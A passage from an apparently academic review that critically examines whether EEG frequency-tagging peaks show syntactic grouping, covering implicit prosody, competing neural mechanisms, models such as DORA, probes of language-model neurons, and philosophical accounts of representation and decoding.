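A brain could therefore produce a half-sentence peak for both without grouping anything. This simple response doesn't explain why the one-plus-three peak was larger, but a response that also distinguished names, verbs and nouns might.

Glushko's thesis makes this possibility more plausible. In her simulated EEG, rarer words evoked a larger response, and the English sentences of 2016 produced peaks at both the phrase rate and the sentence rate. When she used the frequency of word pairs instead, only the phrase-rate peak appeared. Neither the thesis nor the later paper uses such a simulation to rule out the same effect in the German sentences. Glushko and colleagues point to the Russian experiment, where changing one vowel moved the syntactic boundary but left the half-sentence peak unchanged. Implicit prosody would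 explain this, since Russian listeners could have divided both versions in the middle. But the two versions also had almost the same words, so a response to word class would explain it equally well.

Syntax itself is the remaining alternative. *Das Bild* is a phrase, even though it lies inside a larger one. Counting the phrases that each word completes, as before, gives a half-sentence power of 4 for *Lars mag das Bild* and 9 for *der Tisch steht da*. A syntactic account can therefore predict a half-sentence peak for both, but on this count the peak should be smaller for one-plus-three sentences like *Lars mag das Bild*. The researchers found a larger peak for those sentences.

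Glushko accepts that the final two-word phrase may contribute to the peak, but argues that syntax can't group the words two and two. In 17 of the 40 one-plus-three sentences, the verb requires an object, so a pair such as *Lars mag* ("Lars likes") is incomplete. In a sentence such as *Hein goes to Bonn*, listeners would normally attach *to Bonn* to *goes* instead of ending the phrase at *goes*. This is a good argument against a syntactic boundary in the middle, but it doesn't rule out the harmonic or the effect of word class as explanations of the peak. An imagined break plausibly explains the peak, but the spontaneous peak alone can't establish that listeners imagined one.

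### Imagining a melody on request

Glushko and colleagues also changed the prosody while keeping the words the same. They raised the pitch and loudness of the second and fourth words, so that the melody rose and fell once every two words. Listeners heard twelve sentences with this melody, then twelve flat sentences with the same syntactic structure, and had to imagine the melody on the flat ones.

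The researchers compared these responses with those to the flat sentences that listeners had heard without any instruction:

| Sentences | Heard melody | Imagined melody |
|---|---|---|
| Two plus two | Larger half-sentence peak (*p* < 0.001) | Larger half-sentence peak (*p* = 0.049) |
| One plus three | Smaller sentence peak (*p* < 0.001) | Smaller sentence peak (*p* < 0.001) and half-sentence peak (*p* = 0.003) |

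The effect of the melody depended on the syntactic structure at both the half-sentence rate (*p* < 0.001) and the sentence rate (*p* = 0.004). People who responded strongly to the heard melody also tended to respond strongly to the imagined one.

The imagined melody is the more important test because it adds nothing to the sound, and the words have the same classes and frequencies with and without the instruction. General effort does not fully explain the result either. If imagining a melody only took attention away from the sentences, the peaks should have shrunk for both kinds, but the half-sentence peak grew for two-plus-two sentences and shrank for the other kind. The experiment is therefore good evidence that what a listener does mentally while hearing a flat recording can change the peaks, although the increase for two-plus-two sentences only just reaches significance.

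It is harder to explain why the melody reduced the response to one-plus-three sentences. If listeners already divide *Lars mag das Bild* in the middle, we might expect a melody that also divides it there to increase the response. In the thesis, Glushko proposes that the melody conflicts with the syntax, so listeners have trouble putting the sentence together. The main explanation in the 2022 paper is that the melody conflicts with the one listeners would have supplied themselves. Listeners would probably mark the break by lengthening *mag* or pausing after it, which the experimenters could not do without disturbing the fixed rate. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them because it does not measure what listeners imagine when no melody is provided.

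When listeners imagined the melody on one-plus-three sentences, both peaks became smaller. This is also consistent with the harmonic explanation, in which the half-sentence peak is a by-product of the response to the sentence.

Another result in the thesis fits the idea of helpful alignment less well. Glushko tried a melody that peaked only on the second word, just before the main boundary in the two-plus-two sentences. She expected it to support their structure, but imagining it reduced the sentence-rate response to them. She also notes that listeners who had just heard twelve sentences with a clear melody might carry over the sentence structure rather than the melody, since people process a structure more easily after encountering it. That could explain the larger peak for two-plus-two sentences, but it is less likely to explain the smaller peaks, because carrying over a correct structure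 should not make the next sentence harder to process.

### If the melody depends on the grammar

A defender of the 2016 interpretation can accept that listeners imagine prosody but argue that they need syntax to know where to put it. Luo and Ding, in *Cortical encoding of acoustic and linguistic rhythms in spoken narratives* (2020), write that people who know the language hear each sentence in a stream of separately synthesized words as a prosodic unit, rather than as a row of isolated syllables. They say that syntactic processing drives the mental construction of the sentence, and that this sentence also has a sound pattern in the mind.

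This reply would save the argument's fourth premise, that listeners group the words, and syntax would be one cause of the grouping. If a listener imagines a break after *fur* because *dry fur* is a noun phrase, the peak is indirect evidence that the listener has found the noun phrase.

The sixth premise, that the peak reflects the grouping operation itself, would still fail, because the recorded activity would come from the imagined melody, at least one step after the syntactic analysis. The peak's size could then vary with how vividly people imagine speech, even if they processed grammar equally well. In a clinic, for example, a weak peak might indicate difficulty with prosody instead of syntax.

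The reply also works better for *dry fur rubs skin* than for *Lars mag das Bild*. To place a break after *mag*, a listener only needs to prefer equal halves and know where words end. The listener may still have analysed the syntax, but the position of the break is not evidence of it. Someone who inferred the syntactic structure from that rhythm would wrongly group *Lars* with *mag*.

Glushko and colleagues conclude that both syntax and prosody contribute to the peaks. The same melody had opposite effects on the two kinds of sentence, which they argue should not happen if only prosody mattered. This is good evidence that sentence structure affects the response somehow. But structure could do this by making a melody easier or harder to apply, in which case all of the recorded signal might still be prosodic. Glushko had left that possibility open in the thesis, concluding that the activity tracks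 either prosodic phrases alone or both prosodic and syntactic ones.

### Loudness and word knowledge in stories

A cue that listeners hear is easier to separate from what they contribute themselves. Luo and Ding did this with coherent Mandarin stories in which syllables came at 4 Hz and every odd-numbered syllable began a word, so word beginnings came at 2 Hz. Most even-numbered syllables completed two-syllable words, but 23% were words by themselves. The experiment therefore concerns words more than phrases.

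Sixteen people listened attentively to synthesized stories with a regular word pattern but no acoustic cue to the words, and their EEG had a peak at 2 Hz, the word rate. Stories without the regular pattern produced no significant peak at that rate, and neither did the regular stories when another 16 people heard them while watching a silent film. A third group heard a person read the stories naturally. The word-rate peak appeared again after the researchers realigned the responses to a regular syllable rate, so it doesn't require artificially even speech.

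Luo and Ding then made either the first or the second syllable of each pair four times as strong. The loud syllables shifted by 250 milliseconds between the two versions, half of a 2 Hz cycle, while the timing of the words stayed the same. A response to loudness should therefore differ in phase by 180° between the versions, and a response to words should have the same phase in both.

The average difference was 41° when people followed the story and 132° when they watched the film. A second experiment with 20 people gave 7° and 96°. Values between 0° and 180° suggest a mixture of responses to words and loudness, with words contributing more when people attend to the story and loudness contributing more when they are distracted. The researchers could cancel one response and keep the other by averaging the two versions with different alignments. The word response was stronger when people attended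 to the story, but the loudness response did not differ reliably with attention.

This cleanly separates a cue in the sound from everything else that makes the response follow words, but it does not separate those other causes from one another. When the loudness response cancels out, the remaining response could come from recognizing the word, predicting its second syllable or hearing the two syllables inwardly as a unit. Luo and Ding say they do not think the word-rate response reflects a single process.

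Statistical controls for prosody in studies of natural speech have the same limit. *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain*, for example, describes a model of brain responses that includes the strength of the prosodic boundary at each word, which an algorithm calculates from pitch, energy and word duration. The control is useful because strong prosodic and syntactic boundaries tend to coincide in the recordings. But the algorithm can't detect a break that the listener only imagines, because an imagined break doesn't change the pitch, energy or duration of the speech.

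Listeners can still supply a prosodic cue after it has been removed from the stimulus. Glushko points out that listeners in the 2016 artificial-language research could have silently imposed a prosodic grouping on the streams without pauses. By then they had learned the rule, but they had also heard training sentences with a pause after each one.

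## Different mechanisms that produce the same peaks

Suppose listeners do join *dry* to *fur* and *rubs* to *skin*, and rely on syntax to do it. The sixth premise, that the peak reflects the grouping operation itself, could still be false, because storing, discarding or interpreting the finished groups would produce peaks at the same rates.

The word "reflects" could also mean two things. Brain activity may change whenever the listener joins two words, so that the recording shows grouping as it happens. Or the slow rhythm may itself join the words, with each half-second cycle combining the words of a half-second phrase. The 2016 paper leaned towards the second claim by proposing tracking as a plausible mechanism for combining small linguistic units into larger ones.

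### Building, holding and clearing

In every row of the table below, the brain groups *dry fur rubs skin* correctly. The rows differ only in which part of the processing the recording detects. The powers come from the earlier formula for four successive responses, and the sentence counts as a phrase.

| What the recording picks up | dry | fur | rubs | skin | Power at 1 Hz | Power at 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
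| Phrases that the listener opens | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Phrases that the listener completes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Items that a new phrase replaces in memory | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Items still in memory after the word | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A listener who predicts structure opens the sentence and the noun phrase at *dry*, then the verb phrase at *rubs*. A listener who waits for the evidence produces the same phrase count as before. Whenever two items combine, one new item replaces them in working memory. The listener therefore drops two words at *fur*, then two words followed by two phrases at *skin*. The last row assumes that the listener discards the finished sentence immediately.

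The first two rows have identical spectra. The third has the same shape at four times the power, which doesn't help identify the mechanism because nobody knows in advance how strongly the brain should respond to each item. Only the last row has a different ratio between the peaks. But a longer response also weakens the 2 Hz peak relative to the 1 Hz peak, so the ratio is a poor guide to the mechanism.

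In Nai Ding's own model, the signal comes from words and phrases that stay active while they are in a "processing buffer", a form of working memory. Ding reproduces simulations of this from 2020 in his reply to his critics. He adds up the activity of everything in the buffer, since EEG and MEG can't separate the groups of neurons involved, and calculates the spectrum of the total. One version of the model builds each phrase after its words have arrived, while another predicts phrases and partly activates them in advance. In both, the simulated recording measures what the listener is keeping in mind, which is a product of the grouping operation and not the operation itself.

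### Binding words by when they fire

Martin and Doumas draw a stronger conclusion in *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure*. They gave the English sentences from the 2016 experiment to DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), a network designed to learn analogies.

DORA is meant to combine words without losing them. Someone who understands *fun games waste time* also knows that *waste* can appear in *long showers waste water*, so *waste* has to remain a separate unit even while it combines with its neighbours. If a network simply activated all four words at once, it would have no record of which belonged together. DORA uses the timing of activity to keep them apart:

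1. The units for the four words fire one after another, each for 250 milliseconds.
2. A unit in a higher layer fires whenever either of two units below it fires, so the unit for *fun games* stays active for half a second.
3. A unit above that fires whenever either phrase unit does, so it stays active for the whole sentence.

In Martin and Doumas's model, a mechanism they call time-based binding produces bursts of activity at the word, phrase and sentence rates, and the spectrum has the same three peaks as the human recordings. Only the word-rate peak remains for lists of unrelated words, while phrases that don't form sentences produce both word-rate and phrase-rate peaks. Frank and Yang's word vectors also produce all three peaks for sentences, although their model does not group words into phrases or sentences.

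To test whether any network that reads words in order would do the same, Martin and Doumas trained a standard recurrent network, which carries information forward from each word to the next. It learned to predict the following words in each sentence perfectly. Of its 50 hidden units, five were consistently active at the word rate and none at the phrase or sentence rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers counted only units whose activity exceeded a fixed threshold. A small increase in activity at every noun would have produced a spectral peak without reaching that threshold.

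Martin and Doumas infer from the resemblance between DORA and the brain that the cortical signal reflects the generation of structure and not "mere" tracking, but the resemblance doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They stress that DORA is not a model of parsing, so it doesn't explain how a listener works out that *fun* belongs with *games*. Its middle layer binds *games* to the role of the thing that wastes and *time* to the role of the thing wasted, and these pairings are not a linguist's phrases. A brain that worked exactly like DORA would have a 2 Hz peak, but the peak would come from binding words to roles.

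Even within DORA, the spectrum can fail to show differences in the model's activity. Jabberwocky produces much the same peaks as real sentences, but a real sentence activated about 71 units in the model's memory on average, and a jabberwocky sentence only about 32.

More precise predictions might distinguish DORA from its rivals, but they are hard to obtain. Bai and colleagues used DORA to predict how brain responses to phrases and sentences should differ. They explain that the model can't specify the frequencies or brain locations of this difference, because these depend on unknown connections between regions.

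### A parser and a stream of faces

Five years after the DORA paper, Martin co-wrote a much more cautious one. In it, Ten Oever and colleagues conclude that recordings like those from 2016 can't by themselves show which computation produced them. They make their case by disputing six statements, some common among people who favour hierarchical models and others among people who favour statistical ones.

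Some have concluded from Frank and Yang's work that the brain doesn't process sentences as wholes, because a network that doesn't do so can produce the peaks. Frank and Yang did not draw this conclusion, and it doesn't follow, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same output, which philosophers call multiple realizability. For the same reason, DORA, a model with sentence units, can't show that the brain has them too.

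Some artificial neural networks represent sentence structure explicitly, so the second statement, that they never do, is also mistaken. Ten Oever and colleagues' counterexample is the Berkeley Neural Parser, a network trained to divide sentences into their grammatical parts. When they ran the 2016 sentences through it, its activity peaked at the sentence rate for sentences, but not for word lists or for separate noun and verb phrases. The peak was strongest in the deepest layer.

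This result contradicts a prediction in the DORA paper. Martin and Doumas had argued that even a parser could not produce such rhythms without time-based binding, and they knew of no language-processing system that had it.

The parser also produced a sentence-rate peak for ungrammatical sequences made by shuffling the words within the sentences. Ten Oever and colleagues describe these sequences as preserving syntactic structure, which probably means that each word class kept a regular position. So even in a system designed to build sentence structure, the peak is weak evidence of correct grouping. It may still reflect structure building, however. This kind of parser assigns a tree to any string of words, so it could have built the same wrong tree every four words.

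The third mistake is to assume that a slow peak requires a slow computation, when a fast computation repeated at a slow rate can also produce one. For example, when vision researchers show people a rapid series of pictures in which every fifth picture is a face, the brain's response peaks at the rate of the faces because something different happens at every fifth picture. Nobody concludes that viewers combine five pictures into a larger unit. Similarly, listeners might join *dry* and *fur* within a few dozen milliseconds, well before *rubs* begins, and the peak at 2 Hz would show how often they do this rather than how long it takes.

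Two more of the statements are about choosing between models. Ten Oever and colleagues deny that the best predictor is always the best explanation, since a network that predicts brain data well may be as hard to understand as the brain. They also deny that training a model on more language than a person could ever hear makes it more realistic.

Finally, Ten Oever and colleagues dispute the claim that statistical models are simpler than hierarchical ones. Finished word vectors look simple, but a network needs an enormous amount of text to produce them. Ten Oever and colleagues argue that a brain would likewise have to integrate information across sentences to acquire them. This is a fair reply to Frank and Yang's argument from simplicity, but it concerns learning. A listener could have learned from thousands of earlier sentences that *fur* is a noun and still not group it with *dry* in the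 present one.

Ten Oever and colleagues want a model of sentence processing to explain more than a single experiment. It should produce something equivalent to understanding, use operations that neurons could plausibly carry out, and account for older findings that the brain treats sentences differently from word lists. They also point to studies of natural language in which hierarchical models fitted EEG and fMRI data better than sequential ones. Natural sentences vary in structure, so models that make the same predictions for *dry fur rubs skin* make different word-by-word predictions for natural language. Comparing those predictions with recordings can therefore favour one model over another.

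### Can a slow rhythm build phrases?

Kazanina and Tavano (2023), in *What neural oscillations can and cannot do for syntactic structure building*, dispute the stronger claim that the rhythm itself groups words into phrases. If each cycle of an oscillation groups the words of one phrase, the cycle has to last about as long as the phrase, and phrases have to follow one another without overlapping. They argue that ordinary language meets neither condition.

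A noun phrase can be as short as *worms* or as long as *the nine-day Albuquerque International Balloon Fiesta*. Kazanina and Tavano analysed 88,378 phrases of two or more words from a collection of parsed text and found lengths from 2 to at least 35 syllables. About a fifth had 12 syllables or more. Short phrases were more common than long ones, but there was no typical length. At four syllables a second, a one-syllable phrase would need an oscillation at 4 Hz, and a 19-syllable phrase would need one at 0.21 Hz.

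Ding replies that nobody believes all phrases last half a second. That was the phrase length in one experiment, and the same study also found responses to sentences that lasted between one and two seconds. He cites Chia-Wen Lo's dissertation, which found that brain activity could still follow sentences in compressed speech at two or three a second. This is a good answer to the objection that tracking works at only one speed. It doesn't explain how a single oscillator could cover such a wide range, but Ding doesn't commit to an oscillator. His group has also questioned whether each linguistic unit has its own frequency. *Complex Mapping between Neural Response Frequency and Hierarchical Linguistic Units* (Zhang, Zou and Ding, 2023) describes neural tracking of syllables in several frequency bands.

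Phrases can also be shorter than words. *A long bug* has three syllables and *caterpillar* has four, so a brain can't rely on a slower rhythm to recognize phrases. Phrases can also contain other phrases. *A remote village* is part of *from a remote village*, which is part of *man in a tunic from a remote village*. Because all three end at the same word, successive cycles of one oscillation can't process them one at a time.

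Ding says his critics have the hypothesis backwards, because it was meant to account for nesting. In *the boy laughed*, some activity should track *the boy* while other activity tracks the sentence. Different groups of neurons can do this at once, even though a sensor outside the head picks up only their sum. Separate groups could also follow a word and a phrase of equal length, so this account handles both nesting and the overlap between words and phrases. But it requires the brain to have a way to assign neurons to every level of a deeply nested sentence, and the 2016 experiments tested only two levels.

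Some related words are not adjacent. In *What did John say that the grey monkey ate?*, the word *what* is the object of *ate*, with seven words between them. A cycle that groups adjacent words can't connect the two. *When linguistic dogma rejects a neuroscientific hypothesis* (Lo, Henke and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the objection that regular chunks would break such dependencies and stop people from understanding the sentence. Ding doesn't discuss this case, though he notes that the 2016 study considered only relatively simple structures. So the objection holds against a theory in which rhythmic chunking builds all syntactic structure, but it has less force against the view that brain activity follows some phrases after another process has found them.

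The fifth objection is that chunking starts too late. Even a short phrase such as *from a remote village* has internal structure, so something must have combined *remote* with *village* before the oscillation could deliver the whole phrase. Experiments on comprehension also indicate that people interpret sentences roughly word by word. Ding's buffer model is consistent with this because it updates the structure after every word.

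Kazanina and Tavano instead explain the peaks as evoked responses that occur as the listener regularly builds phrases and clears them from working memory. This is less damaging to the sixth premise than it may seem, because if part of the response comes from building phrases, the peak does reflect grouping in the weaker sense. The critics reject a different claim, that the rhythm causes the grouping.

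Ding accuses them of two inconsistencies. They dismiss the peaks as a possible effect of clearing memory, yet they praise a study by Nelson and colleagues in which high-gamma power (fast brain activity) fell whenever a piece of structure was complete and left working memory. They also argue at length that phrases have no regular duration, then suggest that listeners clear a phrase or two at regular intervals of about six words. Both criticisms are reasonable. But a fall in activity at the end of a phrase shows when the event happened, while a spectral peak shows only how often it happens, so researchers can learn more about what the brain is doing from evidence like Nelson's.

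By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Ding defends the claim that brain activity follows structures that listeners have built. His critics deny that a rhythm builds those structures, but still think that interactions between oscillations at different frequencies might help to relate distant words. Neither the peaks nor Ding's reply shows that the rhythm joins the words. Coopmans, Mai and colleagues (2023) argue in *What oscillations can do for syntax depends on your theory* that how much an oscillation could do also depends on what one takes structure building to involve.

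### Peaks inside language models

Researchers can record every unit of a language model without noise, so a model might seem a better place to look for the mechanism. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, by An, Song and colleagues, including Ding (2025), applied frequency tagging to six models released between 2019 and 2024: GPT-2, Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. The researchers joined four-syllable Chinese sentences, or four-word English ones, into continuous text and recorded the models' "MLP neurons". Each layer of these models has one part that mixes information between word positions and another that processes each position separately. An MLP neuron is a single number that the model calculates in the second part.

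A language model's input doesn't include how fast words arrive. The model produces one set of activations per piece of text. An and colleagues averaged these to get one value per Chinese syllable or English word, then assigned the values a rate of 4 Hz. In their spectra, 1 Hz means "every four words" and 2 Hz means "every two words". Frequencies above 2 Hz can't be measured with only four values per second. If the researchers had chosen 40 Hz instead, the same neurons would have peaked at 10 and 20 Hz. The peaks can't come from a slow oscillation that groups words, because the network doesn't contain one.

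An and colleagues selected neurons in four steps, separately for each frequency *f*:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to the neuron's activations and take the value at *f*.
2. Shuffle the activations 1,000 times. Keep the neuron if its original value lies outside the middle 95% of the shuffled values.
3. Compare the original text with a control in which the words of each sentence are in random order. Convert the amplitudes for each text to *z*-scores, which give the distance from the average in standard deviations, and calculate the difference between the two, *z*(*n*), for each neuron *n*.
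4. Keep the neuron if *z*(*n*) ≥ μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these differences.

The neurons that remain at 1 Hz are called "sentence neurons", and those that remain at 2 Hz are called "phrase neurons". The last two steps were needed because the neurons that passed the shuffling test were spread almost evenly across the layers.

This rule almost guarantees one of An and colleagues' main findings, that all six models contain neurons dedicated to sentences and phrases. The final cut-off is two standard deviations above the mean for neurons in the same model. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2.3% of values exceed that cut-off, however small the differences between them. Some neurons would probably qualify even in a model that barely responded to phrases.

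The shuffling test may also miss neurons it should find. An and colleagues call the value they test the "real part" of the amplitude. If this is the real part of the Fourier coefficient, and the text begins at the start of a sentence, the 1 Hz value depends only on the difference between the neuron's activity at the first and third words. A neuron active only at the last word of each sentence would fail the test, even though it would mark complete sentences perfectly.

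The word-order control is a more serious problem. An and colleagues added it because of Frank and Yang's work, and it does stop word classes from recurring at fixed positions, but it also destroys the phrases. A neuron that responds to nouns would peak at 2 Hz for the original English sentences and not for the randomized ones, so it could qualify as a phrase neuron even if it doesn't group words into phrases. The control isolates "the syntactic and lexical contribution", as An and colleagues write, but it doesn't separate the two. Streams like *rough give, ill tell*, which Burroughs and colleagues played to human listeners, would be a better control.

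The selected neurons were most common in the later layers of the Llama models and GLM-4, in the middle layers of GPT-2 and in the early layers of the Gemma models. An and colleagues take this to mean that Gemma processes syntax early. But early layers are also closest to the model's initial word vectors, which already distinguish nouns from verbs, so neurons that only detect word classes might well appear there too.

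Newer versions had a smaller share of such neurons in their densest layer: 4.5% for Llama 3.1 against 11% for Llama 2, and 22% for Gemma 2 against 27% for Gemma. The researchers suggest that some neurons in the newer models may have shifted from syntax to other abilities. But because the cut-off is relative, these percentages mainly show how the selected neurons are distributed and are little guide to how much of a model deals with syntax.

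### Twenty-six patients and six models

An and colleagues also recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 26 native Chinese speakers, who heard nine four-syllable sentences per trial. They tested the phase coherence at each recording site against shuffled values. Sites that peaked at the phrase rate became less common from the primary auditory cortex towards the inferior frontal gyrus, while sites that peaked at the sentence rate became more common.

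In the language models, layers with many sentence neurons also had many phrase neurons (correlations between 0.75 and 0.99). Across brain regions, the corresponding correlations were about −0.2 in each hemisphere and not significant. An and colleagues conclude that the brain separates the two levels of structure, while the models handle them together.

This contrast is less certain than it appears. With only twelve brain regions, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.4. The brain sites had to pass only the shuffling test, while the neurons also had to pass the comparison with randomized text. Some of the agreement in the models may arise simply because a neuron that responds to one word in every four has power at both 1 Hz and 2 Hz.

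The researchers then compared the models with the brain. For each model neuron and each brain recording site, they calculated how similar the spectra were between every pair of six sets of trials, and correlated the two patterns of similarity. The average correlations for sentences were 0.51 to 0.65 in the left hemisphere, which is dominant for language in most people, and 0.41 to 0.45 in the right. But six sets give only 15 pairs, and the averages include only the 100 sites that best matched each layer. Picking the best matches from many sites raises the average even if many of those matches are due to chance.

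The ranking of old and new models also depends on the method. Llama 3.1 resembled the brain less than Llama 2 did in this analysis, but it scored slightly higher for phrases (0.451 against 0.446) in a second analysis, which used the models to predict the brain responses.

Results from more natural text show most clearly how easily a peak can be overinterpreted. An and colleagues gave the models sentences from dialogue, news and literature, each eight or nine syllables long in Chinese or eight or nine words in English. The eight-unit sentences produced peaks at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 Hz, and the nine-unit sentences at about 0.44, 0.89, 1.33 and 1.78 Hz. The researchers attribute the peaks above the sentence rate to phrases of two, three or four syllables and to a "breath group" that covers half a sentence.

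All these frequencies are whole multiples of the sentence rate, which is 4/8 = 0.5 Hz for the first set and 4/9 ≈ 0.44 Hz for the second. A neuron that responded once per sentence, for example at the first word, would produce these four peaks in each case and no others below the 2 Hz limit, without having to detect phrases. Phrases may still contribute to the peaks, but the sentences vary so much in structure that few phrases can recur at fixed positions. The sentences' equal length is enough to explain where the peaks occur.

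A peak in a language-model neuron shows that its activation changes regularly with a word's position in the stream. The activation can depend on earlier words, so the neuron may be following the phrase, but it may equally be following word class or the start of each sentence. An and colleagues chose MLP neurons partly because earlier research had found that some of them control how a model recalls facts. But they did not switch off or alter any of the neurons they identified as sentence or phrase neurons, so they have no evidence that the models' predictions depend on those neurons.

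## When information in a system counts as a representation

An experimenter finds a 2 Hz peak by calculating a spectrum from the recordings, and the listener's brain has no access to that spectrum. So even if the experimenter can learn something about phrases from it, the rest of the brain may not be able to.

Many researchers reserve the word "representation" for information that a system uses. The neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) tie it to the function a pattern of activity serves. The philosopher Nicholas Shea looks for internal states that stand in an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and for internal processes that act on those states to perform some task. On an account like his, a phrase-rate peak could at most establish the correlation. Shea adds that there is not yet a strong consensus about what representation is.

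### What the brain can read

De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that whether a physical signal carries information depends on what receives it. In their example, a thermostat sends current along a wire to a heater. One heater might run for as long as the current flows, another might switch on or off whenever a pulse arrives, and a third might respond only to the exact timing of the pulses. An engineer who measured the average current could predict what the first heater does but would learn little about the third.

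Neuroscientists are often in the engineer's position, because they don't know which aspect of a neuron's activity affects the next neuron. It could be the rate of firing, its timing or a pattern across many cells. EEG and MEG add a further difficulty. The fields they measure might be like steam from a factory, which rises whenever the factory is working but contributes nothing to production. (Neurons in laboratory preparations can respond to the electric fields around them, so the fields may do something after all.)

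De-Wit and colleagues also point out that the brain has no access to an average over trials, such as evoked power or phase coherence. A phase coherence of 0.4 describes how closely the phases of 30 trials align, and during any one trial the others are over or haven't happened yet. The peak may still mark activity that the brain does use, but researchers need evidence about that activity itself.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, examine the inference from decoding to representation, which they call the "decoder's dictum". They reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

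1. If a decoder can distinguish two conditions, the brain activity contains information about them.
2. If a group of neurons represents something, there must be some way to decode it from their activity.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a form the system can use.
4. A linear classifier reads activity in much the same way as the brain does.
5. So if a linear classifier can decode something, the activity probably represents it.

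They object mainly to the fourth premise. A neuron may add up weighted inputs, as a linear classifier does, but it need not use the same weights or even the same inputs. Training gives the classifier whatever weights best separate the conditions. In one vision study they cite, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex (V1) but only 65% from V5/MT+, the area that specializes in motion. A failure to decode can also mislead. In macaques, single neurons in one face-processing region distinguish individual faces, but a decoder using fMRI data from the same region could not.

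Decoding can succeed even when the system does not use the decoder's categories. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. The decimal digits of 13 do not resemble its binary form, 1101, but a systematic mapping between the two schemes was enough for decoding to work. A similar mapping links word class to phrase position in the 2016 English sentences.

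### Adding a link to behaviour

A defender of decoding can reply that decoding becomes good evidence of representation when it also predicts what people do. Ritchie and colleagues describe an fMRI experiment by Williams and colleagues in which people judged the shapes of objects. A classifier could decode the shape category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex. But the lateral occipital cortex was the only region where the classifier's success depended on whether the person answered correctly, which suggests that activity there, and not in the early areas, guided the answers.

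Ritchie and colleagues accept that a link to behaviour is valuable but don't think it is enough to show representation. A region can hold information that correlates with behaviour but that later stages can't use until another region reformats it. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether a person sees a visual illusion, but V1 mainly encodes simple features such as orientation, so it probably influences later processing without representing what the person sees.

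They would prefer a link that follows from a psychological model of how people make the judgment. In signal detection theory, a well-established model of decisions, people respond faster when the evidence is further from the boundary between two answers. Carlson and Ritchie found the same relationship in brain data. People categorized an object faster when the pattern of brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary.

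Both sides count behaviour as evidence, so they are closer than the phrase "the dictum is false" implies. The strength of that evidence depends on how specifically the signal predicts behaviour. Alertness could explain a general correlation between good decoding and good performance, but it is a much less likely explanation if the signal predicts which mistake a person will make about a particular sentence.

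### What control over the stimulus establishes

Experimenters who choose the stimulus can draw one causal conclusion without any link to behaviour. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) starts from two kinds of model. An encoding model, *P*(*X* | *S*), predicts brain activity *X* from the stimulus *S*, and a decoding model, *P*(*S* | *X*), predicts the stimulus from the activity.

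If a feature of brain activity varies with the stimulus, the stimulus may cause the feature, the feature may cause the stimulus, or something else may cause both. An experimenter who picks the stimulus at random rules out the last two. The stimulus must then cause the feature, either directly or through other brain activity.

The same conclusion doesn't follow when a feature is useful for decoding. Suppose that one electrode picks up the response to speech plus the voltage from eye blinks *B*, while another picks up only the blinks:

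*X*₁ = *S* + *B* and *X*₂ = *B*, so *S* = *X*₁ − *X*₂

Suppose one electrode picks up both responses to speech and blinks, and a second picks up blinks but doesn't respond to speech. A decoder works better with both electrodes because it can use the second to subtract the blinks from the first. A decoder can also give no weight to a region that does respond to the stimulus. If the stimulus affects one region and that region affects another, the second region may add nothing to what the decoder already gets from the first.

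Combining the two models can reveal indirect effects. If a feature varies with the stimulus but doesn't help decode it once all the other features are available, the stimulus affects it only indirectly, at least relative to the features the researchers measured. Weichwald and colleagues tried this on the EEG of 18 men who were told either to rest or to plan an arm movement. Rhythms over sensorimotor or visual areas seemed to respond directly to the instruction, while activity in the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, two regions nearer the middle of the brain, responded only through other cortical processes.

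The first rule applies to the comparison between sentences and shuffled syllables. Ding and colleagues decided which stream to play, so the extra peaks are effects of the stream. But the rule treats the stimulus as one variable, and a stream of sentences differs from a shuffled one in its phrases, its word classes and its meaning all at once. Suppose that grouping adds *a* to the response and regular word classes add *b*:

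response = *aG* + *bC*

*G* and *C* are each 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. Comparing sentences (1, 1) with shuffled syllables (0, 0) gives *a* + *b*. Randomizing the order of the streams can make the estimate of this sum reliable, but it can't separate *a* from *b*. That requires streams that have one property without the other, like those of Zhao and colleagues. Even then, *a* includes the effect of anything else that always accompanies grammatical phrases.

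The rule gives less support to the comparison between Mandarin and English speakers, because nobody randomly assigned people to grow up with Mandarin.

### Information, use and error

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a "representation". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, wants a stricter sense that can help to explain why a language model succeeds or fails. In her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

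- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

She regards these as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition. To test for information, a researcher trains a probe and checks that it succeeds on new inputs. To test for use, the researcher removes some of the information about the property from the activations, changes nothing else in them, and checks whether the network performs worse.

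Harding illustrates the third criterion with an invented case. The language model BERT wrongly classifies *John danced waltzes across the room* as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has misclassified *waltzes* as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some internal state can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. Correlation alone doesn't allow for such errors. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's view, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. Smoke from a stage machine therefore carries no information about a fire, rather than false information.

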